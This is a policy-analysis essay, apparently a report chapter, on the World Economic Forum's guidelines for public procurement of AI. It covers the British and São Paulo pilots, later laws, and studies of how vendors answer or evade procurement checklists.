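The trials changed the guidance. They helped persuade the team to write the workbook, and the World Economic Forum says the British testing also led to step-by-step documents, which it described in June 2020 as in use across departments.

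It is harder to establish that the trials changed what anyone bought. The account of the two purchases is a separate module in the toolkit, which the World Economic Forum's *Pilot* page introduces with praise from Caroline Dinenage, then Britain's digital minister. The makers of the guidelines thus published the report on their own trial, and although they were well placed to know what had happened, they had an interest in a good result. A comparison with similar tenders written without the guidelines would be stronger evidence, as would an example of a supplier that lost a bid because of a question the guidelines prompted.

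The toolkit's most detailed British success story, about the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, has a different problem. The agency had not asked for AI in its tender, but it ended up with a model that grouped garages by how they carried out annual car tests. The model used three months of data, including how long each test took, when it took place and whether the car passed. The agency checked the model against garages it already knew had broken the rules, then gave every garage a risk score. Examiners still decided which scores to act on.

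The agency also made some sensible purchasing choices by having one supplier build the model and another test it, and by owning all the intellectual property. According to the World Economic Forum, examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits fell by 50%, and disciplinary action against garages rose.

But the British government had already described this project, with the same 50% figure, in its general guide to using AI in June 2019, three months before the Forum's draft appeared. The workbook sorts the agency's experience under the guidelines that were easier or harder to implement, so a reader could think the agency had been following them. The project is evidence that some of the advice is sound, since a public body that bought in roughly this way did well, but not that the guidelines led anyone to buy that way.

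### An ageing text under a new law

The living document has not changed much. In September 2025 the government's page for the guidelines listed no update since the day of publication, and in November 2025 the text carried no withdrawal notice. The AI Standards Hub, a British online catalogue of AI standards and guidance, still included the guidelines in August 2026, though a catalogue entry doesn't settle their official status. The guidelines have also reached readers outside central government through Health Business' *AI*, a trade magazine article that recommends them to people who buy for the health service.

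The government has since reorganised the bodies behind the guidelines, breaking up the business department in 2023 and folding the Office for AI into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024. The guidelines still list an Office for AI address for feedback.

The technology has changed even more. The guidelines mostly concern machine learning of the kind common in 2020, in which a supplier trains a system on the buyer's own records. According to guideline 3, officials should not spend time discussing a purchase if no data will be available. That made sense for a tool that predicts which garages break the rules. But a department that buys 5,000 licences for a general-purpose chatbot may supply no training data. Its main worries are what staff type into the chatbot, what the chatbot makes up, and what happens when the supplier replaces the model halfway through the contract.

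A footnote in the PDF edition lists three sets of procurement regulations from 2015 and 2016. These have also changed, as the Procurement Act 2023 replaced them for most new purchases in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 February 2025. The guidelines recommend the innovation partnership, a special procedure for developing new products, which no longer exists in its old form. Buyers can now design their own multi-stage competition under a single flexible procedure. This part of the guidelines is out of date, but the advice behind it, to test prototypes before committing, has become easier to follow.

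The Act has no special rules for AI, but two of its general rules overlap with the guidelines. Buyers must have regard to the importance of "maximising public benefit", which the Act does not define. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, they must also set at least three performance indicators and publish the supplier's results at least once a year. A department that buys a system for ranking benefit claims could use the share of urgent claims the system misses as one indicator. The 2020 guidelines only advise buyers to agree with the supplier on how to monitor the system. The duty to publish is stronger because suppliers know that future customers can read the results. But there is no sign that this duty came from the Forum's work, since it applies equally to road repairs and school meals.

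Officials can now get day-to-day advice from the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. It covers generative AI and the whole life of a system, and one of its ten principles is to work with purchasing colleagues from the start. Its section on buying AI refers readers to the 2020 guidelines for best practice, so it has not fully replaced them.

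The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 also called for an AI Knowledge Hub, a single place for guidance, case studies and reusable software. The plan emphasises speed much more than the guidelines do. On the day it was published, Sanchez-Graells pointed out in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* that it wants the public sector to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI products. A hub could make the guidance easier to find, but it won't help much if the documents in it contradict each other or no longer fit the law.

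### What buyers in local government found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, looked at this problem in two studies in 2024. *Buying AI* reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, policy and legislation that a council might need to consult when buying AI, including the 2020 guidelines. It examined only texts, so it could show whether the advice was clear and consistent but not whether anyone followed it.

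The institute concluded that councils had no clear, comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. Important terms such as fairness and public benefit lacked usable definitions, and councils had to work out for themselves how the documents fitted together.

The 2020 guidelines are open to the same criticism. They recommend that buyers make public benefit a main driver of their decision, but don't define it. They also recommend an AI impact assessment and list what it should contain, from users' needs to unintended consequences. They suggest data protection and equality assessments as "a useful starting point" for the method, and add the Canadian example. A council officer could easily end up filling in three overlapping forms, or deciding that one of them is enough.

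For *Spending Wisely*, the institute carried out research with people who use these texts, including local government and others involved in procurement. It found that councils struggled with scattered guidance and often lacked the skills, time and bargaining power to question suppliers properly. Its recommendations included consolidated guidance, a standard for algorithmic impact assessments (questionnaires that a buyer completes before using a system) and a national taskforce on buying AI for local government. Qualitative research like this can't establish how many councils have these problems, but it does explain why another well-written checklist might make little difference. A small council may know which question to ask a large software company and still be unable to insist on an answer.

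Central departments, the guidelines' intended readers, have more staff and more bargaining power, but they don't always comply even with compulsory rules. Since 2024 the government has required them to publish records of certain algorithmic tools under a common transparency standard. By January 2025 the public site held only 33 records, according to the Public Accounts Committee of Parliament in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Officials probably follow voluntary guidelines even less often, since ignoring them leaves no public record.

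### The level of influence

Britain reached the second of the four levels, adoption. The government published the guidelines under its own name, adapted them to its laws and was still recommending them to buyers almost five years later. Most Forum documents are not taken up this fully, but a British official had helped write these, which contributed a good deal to their adoption.

The guidelines may have changed decisions at the Food Standards Agency and the business department, which used them while spending public money, but the evidence for this comes from those who produced the guidelines. The only impressive figure for results in the British material is from the vehicle agency, which achieved it before the guidelines existed.

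## Pilots in Brazil and other countries

The best-documented trials of *AI Procurement in a Box* took place in Brazil. In 2021 the Forum's affiliated centre there applied the toolkit at the São Paulo metro and the Hospital das Clínicas, the University of São Paulo's teaching hospital. The centre was a partnership between the Forum, the federal government, the state of São Paulo and private companies.

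The World Economic Forum reported on both trials in a May 2022 white paper, *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box*. As in Britain, the people who ran the trials also wrote them up. One lead author, Rafael Carvalho de Fassio, was a São Paulo state attorney on loan to the Forum as a fellow. The other, Clara Langevin, led the Brazilian centre's AI work. The metro's chief executive and the president of the hospital's innovation council signed the foreword.

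### The São Paulo metro

The metro, a state-owned company, wanted to find worn or damaged track before it failed. When a fault appeared, maintenance crews often had to go onto the track, which held up the trains. According to the white paper, these interruptions totaled 1,840 minutes over four years and affected about 460,000 passengers.

The problem was smaller than it looks from those numbers. The delays averaged little more than a minute a day, and 460,000 is about an eighth of the passengers the metro carried on a single weekday before the pandemic. Langevin (2022) estimated in *Sugestões para novo marco regulatório da inteligência artificial*, a submission to a Senate commission, that replacing track and train components too early also cost 1.7 million reais (roughly $330,000) in 2020. Langevin expected significant savings from automating most track inspections too, but gave no figure.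 Whether the system was worth buying would have depended heavily on its price.

The plan was to mount sensors and high-definition cameras on trains and have AI analyse the images in real time. The metro's engineers would use the results to decide which sections needed work.

Brazilian officials often buy through reverse auctions, in which suppliers underbid one another to provide something the buyer has already specified. This works for standard goods such as office chairs, but not for a system that nobody has built yet. The metro chose an *encomenda tecnológica* (technology order), a procedure for buying unproven technology. The buyer describes a problem that no product on the market can solve and pays one or more suppliers to develop a solution. The buyer can choose the supplier most likely to succeed rather than the cheapest, and pays for the work done even if the project fails. Brazil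 used this procedure in 2020 to secure the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine while trials were still under way.

The procedure fits guideline 1, which is to describe the problem and leave the solution to the bidders. Brazil's Innovation Law has allowed such orders since 2004, so the toolkit did not create this option, but it may have encouraged the metro to use it. Officials tend to avoid unusual procedures because they have to explain to auditors why an ordinary purchase would not do. The metro may have found this hard to explain, since railways elsewhere already used cameras to inspect track.

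For the tender, the Brazilian centre wrote an algorithmic impact assessment based on the Canadian government's questionnaire. The white paper describes it as the first use of such an assessment in Brazil. According to Langevin, an assessment should cover at least the following:

- how sensitive and representative the data are, and whether people have consented to their use
- whether the project is in a sensitive field, such as health, policing or transport
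- which communities it would affect, how badly and how probably
- what it could cost the government and other people
- how much influence it would have on public decisions, including the risk of depending on one supplier

For cameras that point at rails, the questions about influence on decisions matter much more than those about personal data. A train could derail if the system misses a crack on a stretch that engineers have stopped inspecting on foot because they trust the system.

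The centre built the assessment into the risk documents that Brazilian buyers already had to prepare. The metro included the main AI risks in its request for proposals and published both documents on its website. This was sensible because officials did not have to fill in a separate, overlapping form, and bidders could see which risks they had to address.

The metro also set up an independent board of specialists to assess the project's risks and fill gaps in its staff's knowledge of the technology. The board was a practical way to follow guideline 7, which asks for a team with a wide range of skills, since a metro may need an expert in image recognition for only a few weeks. But a 2018 federal decree already allowed buyers to appoint expert committees for technology orders, so the board can't be credited entirely to the toolkit. The white paper doesn't describe any advice from the board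 that changed the tender.

### What happened to the track system

There appears to be no public record of a signed contract, an installed system or an evaluation. In an article published the same month as the white paper, the World Economic Forum said the metro was still "preparing to buy" the system.

A later slide presentation by Metrô de São Paulo, with data up to September 2025, covers several tools for predicting faults, including a first version of an AI tool at two stations, equipment that measures the wear on train wheels, and sensors for the temperature and load of wheelsets. It does not include the track-monitoring system. This is only weak evidence that the metro never bought the system, because a short presentation would not necessarily list every tool.

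In the pilot, the metro published an AI risk assessment with its tender, which it would probably not have done without the Brazilian centre, which wrote the template. This is better evidence of a changed decision than anything from the British trials, since it doesn't rest only on the Forum's account of how useful the guidelines were. But it shows only a change in how the metro prepared the tender. Without a contract or a losing bid to examine, nobody can tell whether the assessment affected the choice of supplier, and there is no evidence of fewer delays.

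The metro would also have been a good place to try the assessment on a more sensitive system. It was building a network of 5,080 cameras on three lines, with AI that identifies and tracks objects and alerts the control centre, according to ANPTrilhos' *São Paulo's subway starts operation of new electronic monitoring system*. In March 2022 public defenders and civil society groups sued the metro over facial recognition in its stations. The white paper came out two months later and doesn't mention the cameras.

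### The Hospital das Clínicas

The second pilot took place at the Hospital das Clínicas and did not involve a particular purchase. The hospital is Brazil's largest health complex, with eight specialised institutes and two auxiliary hospitals. It ran more than 60 separate IT systems and wanted to combine their data for treatment, teaching and research.

The hospital began building a data lake, a central store that takes in records from many systems in their original form and prepares them for other uses. It trained staff to enter and document data correctly, and started writing rules for anonymizing health records and for checking the ethics of algorithms made by its own staff or by suppliers.

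The hospital also reorganised, and according to the white paper, three units made the project possible: NETI, which connects the hospital's systems; InovaHC, which brings researchers and entrepreneurs together; and In.Lab, which develops and tests AI models.

The data lake was unfinished in May 2022, but the white paper reports that it had already helped to train Rad-vid, a model that helps doctors diagnose COVID-19 from lung images. The hospital had launched Rad-vid in 2020, before the pilot began, so it is hard to credit the pilot with the model. The toolkit may have given the hospital a useful checklist for work it was already doing.

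The white paper calls this preparatory work "phase zero" and concludes that many public bodies need to do it before the guidelines can help them. It covers four areas:

1. **Infrastructure:** enough hardware, software and storage.
2. **People:** staff who understand AI, whether the public body hires them or trains its own.
3. **Organisation:** someone in charge of data across departments that may each have built their own systems.
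4. **Data quality:** records that are complete, consistent and representative.

Guideline 5 already advised buyers to check whether the necessary data exist, but offered little help if the data were missing. Suppose a town wants to predict which patients will miss appointments, but its three clinics each record absences differently, and one doesn't distinguish cancellations from no-shows. The town could spend months repairing old records, or it could start collecting the data properly and wait until it has enough. The white paper advises officials to weigh these two options, though neither would let the town issue an AI tender this year.

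Poor data can also reduce competition. A start-up may need the buyer's records to build a model, while a large supplier can offer one it trained elsewhere. A government that can't provide usable data is therefore more likely to buy from an established company. Governments also need data to retrain imported products for local conditions. Without it, a town might end up with a foreign model that works badly on its patients and that it can't fix.

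In discussions with the Brazilian centre, local participants said that municipal bodies were much less likely to adopt AI than state or federal ones, mainly for technical reasons. So the toolkit suits a large hospital in São Paulo much better than a small town, although the town probably needs more help.

The two pilots also left parts of the toolkit untested. The white paper lists guidelines 1, 4, 7 and 10 for the metro and 5, 6 and 8 for the hospital. Neither list includes guidelines 2 (public benefit and risk), 3 (government strategy) or 9 (monitoring and maintaining a system after the purchase), although the metro's impact assessment covered much of guideline 2. The British pilots were also too short to test guideline 9 properly.

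### AI that governments build themselves

The toolkit covers only purchases, which is a serious gap in Brazil. In 2020 the campaign group Transparência Brasil counted 44 AI tools in the Brazilian public sector. Public bodies had built at least 33 internally, and five came from non-commercial partnerships with universities and research institutions. That leaves at most six, or about one in seven, from commercial contractors, so purchasing rules would not have covered most of the tools.

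The white paper's comparison with the United States supports the same conclusion but gives the wrong number of tools. It puts the in-house share at 84 of 142 tools, or 53%, but 84 of 142 is 59%. The study it cites examined 142 federal agencies and found 157 uses of AI, so 53% is right and the total should be 157.

These counts weight every tool equally, so a chatbot that gives a library's opening hours counts as much as a program that sorts court cases. Neither measures spending or the number of people affected. They also predate the boom in generative AI. Few public bodies could train a large language model, so the share that depends on a commercial supplier has probably grown. But an office that builds its own benefits assistant on a bought model may treat it as an in-house project and skip the questions it would have asked a supplier.

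In-house systems can also be harder for outsiders to examine. A purchase usually leaves a public record of the tender, the bidders and the contract. When a tax office asks its own programmers to build a model that selects people for audit, it may publish nothing.

The white paper's answer is to require the same impact assessments for in-house systems as for purchased ones. This is clearly right, because the risk to a taxpayer is the same whether the programmer works for the tax office or for a contractor. Most of the questions also carry over easily, since an in-house team can explain where its data came from as well as a supplier can.

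Enforcement is harder for in-house projects than for procurement, because a buyer can reject a bidder that gives a poor answer, while an in-house team is often assessing its own project for its own managers. The white paper leaves to future research whether governments should create a body to review the assessments. For high-risk systems, it suggests adding outside certification, but warns that this could shut out small suppliers if few of them can get certified. One of the two certification programmes it cites came out of a partnership with the Forum.

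### How the Forum proposed to measure success

The white paper ends with a table of measures for future pilots. The paper calls them five indicators, but the table has six groups and 32 measures, one of which appears twice. The selection below sorts some of them by what they could show.

| Group | Activity and capacity | Adoption | Possible signs of a changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge absorption | Workshops held; active participants | Formal commitment to the guidelines | None |
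| Institutional maturity | Disciplines in the team; whether there is an IT department | None | None |
| Procurement process | Earlier AI tenders in the country | Use of the Forum's evaluation tool | Guidelines applied in the tender; proposals received |
| Life-cycle preparedness | Training sessions; staff who attended | None | Contract terms on the supplier's continuing role; clause on bias or drift; planned audits |
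| Privacy and ethics | Whether a data protection law exists | Completion of a risk assessment | A body to oversee the project |
| Dissemination | Media mentions; events; presentations | None | None |

Even on a generous reading, only six of the 32 measures could show that a decision changed. A centre would also have to compare those six with the buyer's earlier technology contracts, which the table doesn't require.

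The table includes the number of articles about the project, but none of its measures shows whether results changed, such as whether trains ran on time. Delay was an obvious measure to use, since the metro already had a figure of 1,840 minutes. It could have measured delay again after installation, ideally also on a line without the new system, to allow for changes in traffic and other maintenance.

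The choice of measures partly reflects what the Forum's centres control. A centre can hold a workshop at any time, but only the metro can publish a tender or sign a contract, according to the white paper. This is a good reason to count workshops as well, but not to leave out delays.

The white paper's chapter on human oversight has a better idea, called a reverse Turing test. A public body sets aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the algorithm, then compares their decisions with the algorithm's. At the metro, engineers could inspect randomly chosen stretches of track without seeing the system's alerts. If they kept finding cracks the system had missed, the metro would have a strong reason to retrain or replace it. The comparison would still need an independent check of the track, because the engineers could be wrong.

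The World Economic Forum's larger ambition was to use government purchases to make the AI industry more ethical. The white paper states more than once that this market-shaping role needs more evidence. Firth-Butterfield, who had promoted the idea when the British partnership began, also signed the foreword.

### Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and India

The white paper lists Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and India among the countries that had hosted "pilots and use cases". But according to the World Economic Forum article, which Langevin and Fassio also helped to write, the toolkit drew on workshops in those three countries and on pilots in the United Kingdom.

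Bahrain's involvement began with an announcement at a Forum meeting in Dalian, China, in July 2019, two months before the first draft of the guidelines came out. Alsop (2019), in *UK and Bahrain pilot AI procurement guidelines across government*, reported that Bahrain would test the guidelines and give feedback. The report does not name any ministry that would use them or anything that Bahrain planned to buy. Bahrain's Economic Development Board, the agency that attracts foreign investment, made the announcement jointly with the Forum, and the board's chief executive used the occasion to praise the country as a testbed for new technology.

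The toolkit includes a real tender from India's patent office, which dropped its accuracy rule after bidders objected. The tender informed the toolkit rather than being shaped by it. In the United Arab Emirates, the only documented activity is workshops.

None of the three countries has a documented purchase that followed the guidelines. The white paper also describes centres in Israel and Japan as "exploring" the toolkit, and calls it one of the most replicated projects in the Forum's network. That may well be true, but a count of countries that treats a workshop the same as the metro's published tender overstates how widely the toolkit was used.

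### Brazil's own guide and later rules

The Brazilian centre published its own *Guia de Contratações Públicas de Inteligência Artificial* (guide to public purchases of AI) in March 2022. People from government, industry, civil society and universities helped write it. It adapts the Forum's advice to Brazilian law, describes the two São Paulo cases and includes the metro's impact assessment as a template for other public bodies.

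Brazilian officials need legal detail because general advice to "buy in stages" leaves out which procedure allows it. *Contratações de Inovação* (Fassio, Radaelli and colleagues, 2022), a guide for the Inter-American Development Bank, covers the same problem for innovative purchases of all kinds. Fassio worked on both this guide and the Forum's white paper, which shows how a fellow can carry ideas between institutions but also makes it difficult to tell which institution influenced the other.

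The technology order, the part of the law that the metro used, has lasted better than its British counterpart. Brazil kept it when replacing its main procurement statute with one passed in 2021. State-owned companies like the metro can also use it under their own law.

Langevin tried to turn the template into a legal requirement. In May 2022 she sent it to the commission of jurists that was drafting an AI law for the Senate and proposed either requiring assessments in the new law or adding them to the risk documents that buyers already prepare. The bill that grew out of the commission's work requires impact assessments for high-risk AI and covers systems that public bodies develop as well as those they buy. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

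This is close to what the white paper recommended, but the similarity doesn't show that the Forum caused it. Brazil's 2021 national AI strategy had already recommended impact assessments for public purchases. Langevin's submission was one of many, and the drafters could also look to Canada and the European Union.

In March 2025, without waiting for the bill, the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, issued a resolution on AI. It applies to systems that courts build as well as those they contract for, and it requires impact assessments for high-risk ones. Courts have built many AI tools of their own, so the resolution covers systems that the Forum's toolkit would have missed.

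The federal government has also written a unified AI guide for public bodies. One of its annexes, *Critérios de identificação e priorização de soluções de IA*, gives criteria for judging whether AI suits a problem and a method for ranking the proposals that pass, including tie-breaking rules. Officials can use it before deciding whether to build or buy a system.

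## How procurement checklists hold up when vendors answer them

In the British and Brazilian trials, the Forum's fellows and staff helped officials use the guidelines. Vendors have different interests, and a company that wants a contract may answer every question on a checklist without telling the buyer much. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, examined how easily a vendor could do this with the Forum's toolkit. Later studies have looked at what real buyers and vendors do.

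### The 2024 study

The four researchers, from Harvard University and University College London, compared the Forum's toolkit with Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is compulsory for federal departments. They spoke to officials who had seen such checklists in use in the Canadian, Brazilian and Singaporean governments. They also asked a machine-learning group at Harvard, the Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab, to look for ways to satisfy the Forum's text while defeating its purpose.

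The lab found only a few subjects missing from the checklists. Most of its tricks relied on reading a requirement narrowly or literally. For example, the guidelines call for a log of a model's training and testing but don't specify its contents, so a vendor could hand over a log that leaves out everything useful. Zick and colleagues worried that officials who can't judge a technical answer will accept any that sounds plausible.

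No vendor or buyer took part in the exercise, so it shows which evasions are possible but not how common they are. The paper also gives few details about the interviews, including how many officials took part. It dates from April 2024, when American governments were drafting their first rules on buying AI, and most of its examples are systems that predict or score something.

### "Too complex to explain"

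Suppose a prison service wants software that predicts which prisoners will reoffend after release. Its tender follows guideline 8 and asks bidders to make the system's decisions as transparent as possible. One vendor replies that its neural network is too complex to explain, and that a simpler model would be less accurate.

The official finds the same trade-off in the World Economic Forum's guidelines. The official doesn't want a less accurate system for decisions about public safety, so drops the question. The vendor has answered it, but the prison service still doesn't know how the system reaches its scores.

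Zick and colleagues point out that a simple model can be just as accurate as a complex one in many health and criminal justice uses. An expert could therefore ask the vendor to build a simple model from the same records, such as a scorecard that gives points for age and past convictions, and test both models on cases that weren't used to build either. If the scorecard does as well, the vendor can't use accuracy to justify the neural network. If the neural network is clearly better, the expert can still examine how it behaves, for example by changing one fact about a prisoner at a time and seeing how much the score changes.

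The workbook encourages buyers to prefer the simplest system that will do the job. But an official has to know that simpler systems can be compared with the vendor's before insisting on the comparison.

The expert's reply works less well for many of the systems that governments buy today. No scorecard can replace a chatbot, and a chatbot's explanation of an answer may not match how it produced that answer, so the buyer has to rely much more on testing what the chatbot does.

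### Equal accuracy, different errors

The same prison service also wants to know whether the software is fair, and the vendor reports that it is equally accurate for black and white prisoners. Zick and colleagues describe a system that is equally accurate for both groups but still discriminates, because when it is wrong, it labels black people high risk and white people low risk.

They give no figures, so the numbers below are invented. These numbers describe a milder version in which both groups suffer both kinds of error.

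| Illustrative figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 500 | 500 |
| Did not reoffend | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 150 | 50 |
| Wrongly rated low risk | 50 | 150 |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Share of people who did not reoffend but had a high-risk rating | 30% | 10% |
| Share of people who reoffended but had a low-risk rating | 10% | 30% |

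The software makes 200 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 80% in both. But someone in group A who would not reoffend is three times as likely to get a high-risk rating as someone like them in group B. If the prison service refuses early release to everyone with that rating, it will needlessly hold 150 people from group A and 50 from group B.

The workbook's requirement 4.5, on error rates in different groups, might not reveal this. The vendor can truthfully answer that it has checked and that the error rate is 20% in both groups.

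A better question would be, "In each group, what share of the people who did not reoffend did your system rate as high risk?" The buyer should also ask, for each group, what share of the people who did reoffend the system rated as low risk. Officials don't need training in statistics to ask these questions once someone has written them down, so a new edition of the workbook could close much of this gap.

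Deciding what to do with the answers is harder. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported a pattern like the one in the table for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in Florida. The tool's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both claims could be true because the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. When those rates differ, no imperfect tool can make a high score mean the same thing in both groups and also make both kinds of error equally common across them. The buyer has to choose which matters more, a policy decision the vendor shouldn't make.

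Even a full table of errors can fail to show a problem if the system predicts the wrong thing. Zick and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that directs healthcare to the patients it predicts will use the most. Its predictions may be very accurate for every group, but people who have struggled to see a doctor have used less care than they needed, so the algorithm again directs less to them.

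Arrests raise a similar problem. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists a state prison tool that predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents may be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A general checklist can prompt buyers to ask what a system predicts, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether that outcome is a good measure of what the buyer cares about.

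Vendors can also choose which facts to report. In another of the Harvard lab's examples, the vendor of a tool that ranks people for a vaccine lists the age, gender, race and insurance status of the patients in its training data. The list looks thorough but omits how many patients had weak immune systems or worked on the front line, which matters a great deal for a vaccine.

### How AI escapes review

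Zick and colleagues interviewed officials who described several ways that procurement checklists end up blank, and a study of American cities found more.

For that study, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. Together, the two studies describe the following routes:

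| Route | Example | Why the buyer skips the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | A parking study that used cameras and AI in one city square | The price is below the threshold for a full procurement |
| Free or donated tool | A transcription service that might expose residents' information | There is nothing to pay for |
| Shared contract | A city "piggybacks" on another government's contract | The terms already exist, and the city often doesn't renegotiate them |
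| AI inside another product | Welfare software that uses AI to decide which claims come first | The agency didn't set out to buy AI |
| AI added later | A note-taking feature in video-call software | The city has already signed the contract |
| In-house system | Most of the AI tools counted in Brazil's public sector | There is no supplier |
| Low risk rating | An agency decides that its own system isn't high-risk | Some rules apply only to high-risk systems |

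One city's procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the city uses a price threshold to sort projects by risk. Cost is a poor measure of risk for AI, though it may be a reasonable one for office furniture. The parking study was cheap because it covered a single square, but that square was in a neighbourhood with a history of heavy policing.

The welfare software is more worrying because it resembles the housing-benefit tool that the toolkit would have covered thoroughly. Caseworkers still assessed every claim, but in an order set by AI. The agency hadn't considered AI at the start, and nothing in its purchasing process made it ask the questions about AI later.

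Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI through routes that involve no formal competition. Their interviews are good evidence that cities use these routes, but they can't establish how much AI cities acquire through each one, because the researchers found the cities through professional contacts and ended up with mostly large ones. A count would require purchase records, and even those might omit free tools.

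Three of the seven cities had partly solved this problem by setting up a separate AI review, which can cover free and cheap tools as well as formal tenders. In one, staff start the review through the same online system they use for purchases, so the reviewers expect to catch nearly everything. Zick and colleagues similarly recommended a check for all AI, even if it only confirms that the risk is low.

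#### When agencies rate their own risk

Agencies have a reason to choose a low rating, since a high one means more work and scrutiny. They may also be unsure which rating is right. One official in charge of AI procurement told Zick and colleagues that agencies most often asked whether their system was risky enough to need extra oversight. Others didn't know the checklists existed.

A formal questionnaire makes the rating more consistent, but the rating still depends on the agency's answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, for instance, calculates an impact level from a department's answers to 65 questions about risk and 41 about how it will reduce that risk.

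California has since shown how much self-rating can miss. A 2023 law requires an annual inventory of the state's high-risk automated systems, defined as those that assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. In the first round, nearly 200 public bodies reported none, according to CalMatters (2025), a California news site, even though the state was already using algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend.

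A year later, the California Department of Technology listed six systems in use. Three were used in prisons and parole, including COMPAS, and another checked unemployment claims for fraud. The prison service had used COMPAS for at least ten years, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

KPBS reported that the technology department attributed the increase to closer questioning of agencies. But the procedure in the inventory calls for interviewing only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Agencies could correct or withdraw their reports after these interviews, and six withdrew theirs. The interviews were much less likely to uncover a system that an agency had never mentioned. To find unreported systems, the department would need to question a sample of the agencies that reported nothing.

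#### Little reaches the public

Outsiders could catch some of these mistakes if they knew what governments had bought. Zick and colleagues found that officials published relatively little about their assessments and were less aware of the need to publish than of the need for experts. Even a good expert can overlook a fault that affects only a few people, but those people, or a group that represents them, may spot it quickly.

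Canada has since become more open, publishing its first federal AI register, which covers 409 systems, in November 2025. But a register that gives only a system's name and purpose doesn't help anyone check the system's errors, so Zick and colleagues wanted governments to publish as much as they safely could about training data, performance and monitoring.

### What happens when cities ask

The interviews by Johnson and colleagues also provide evidence of how vendors respond to real buyers, which the Harvard exercise could not. Some vendors were helpful. One company that sold autonomous drones was open about where they worked poorly, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places.

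The researchers heard many more stories of vendors that refused to provide information. Companies often claimed it was their intellectual property. Some would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Others refused to break down accuracy by demographic group. Without that breakdown, the buyer could not get even the accuracy figures that were equal across groups in the prison example, let alone the two kinds of error behind them.

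Cities also struggled to interpret the answers they did get. Jennifer (a pseudonym), a privacy manager in a large city, said she asked vendors for a statistic that measures how well a model fits the data, but her department could not tell whether the number was good. In another city, staff bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would make things up, because the vendor never raised it.

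Cities usually had to sign a contract before they could try a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall, and several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before the problems appeared. One city that could not reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Even good questions may therefore not protect a buyer that cannot act on the answers. Rebecca, also a pseudonym, worked in a city whose policy required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she refused to buy the product. Reviewers in some other cities could not refuse a purchase, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had fallen short of the city's standards.

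### What vendors write down

The most direct test of vendors' answers is *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026), which studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments founded in 2023, created the FactSheet so that buyers could ask every company the same questions. More than 300 public-sector organisations have used it.

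The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers separately scored the forms from 1 to 3 and then settled their disagreements. They used criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group.

The vendors were best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. They did much worse on the questions that help a buyer judge bias or reliability. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". On testing, 21 forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. None of the results vendors reported came from publicly available test data, so a buyer could not easily compare products.

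Some vendors answered a different question from the one on the form. When asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. A busy agency might want to know this, but it doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

The interviews help explain these answers. Completed forms go into a searchable registry, and several vendors treated them as advertising. They also feared that competitors would read their answers in the registry or get them through a public records request. Many didn't have the information, because they had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it. The hypothetical vendors in the Harvard exercise mostly knew the answers and avoided giving them. Vendors that don't know are a harder problem for a checklist, since rewording the question won't produce the missing facts.

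Vendors would probably give somewhat better answers in a Forum-style tender than these results suggest. The FactSheet is often voluntary and rivals can read it, whereas in a tender the buyer scores a bidder's answers and may write them into the contract. However, all the vendors in the study had chosen to engage with a group that promotes responsible AI, and other companies may disclose even less. The cities in the earlier study also met refusals in formal tenders.

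Because vendors fear competitors, they may give worse answers if every answer is published, which is a problem for the openness that Zick and colleagues recommended. As a compromise, a buyer could collect detailed answers in confidence and publish the results of its own tests.

### What a checklist is still good for

None of these studies measured whether buyers choose better systems with a checklist than without one, but they help in judging the main arguments for having one.

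The best-supported argument is that a checklist reminds experts what to ask. Zick and colleagues compare it to a pilot's checklist, which makes a trained pilot safer but doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane. Their red team found few missing subjects, which suggests that an expert who followed the Forum's text would at least consider most of the right ones. The FactSheet study also supports this argument. Its expert reviewers, working from a list of criteria, could tell informative answers from empty ones and mostly agreed on the scores. The GovAI Coalition's reviewers, who mainly checked that forms were complete, would have missed much of this difference.

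There is less evidence that a checklist shows novices when to call an expert. It may work for someone like Jennifer, who could see that she didn't understand the number in front of her, but it is less likely to work when the vendor's answer sounds reasonable, as in the prison example, because the official doesn't suspect a problem. Some governments that Zick and colleagues studied had expert units ready to help, and still found it hard to get agencies to contact them. Those units dealt with only a few AI purchases a year and had time to pursue each agency, which would be impossible now that AI is in so many products. An official can now ask an AI model to suggest follow-up questions, which may help but doesn't ensure that the vendor will answer them.

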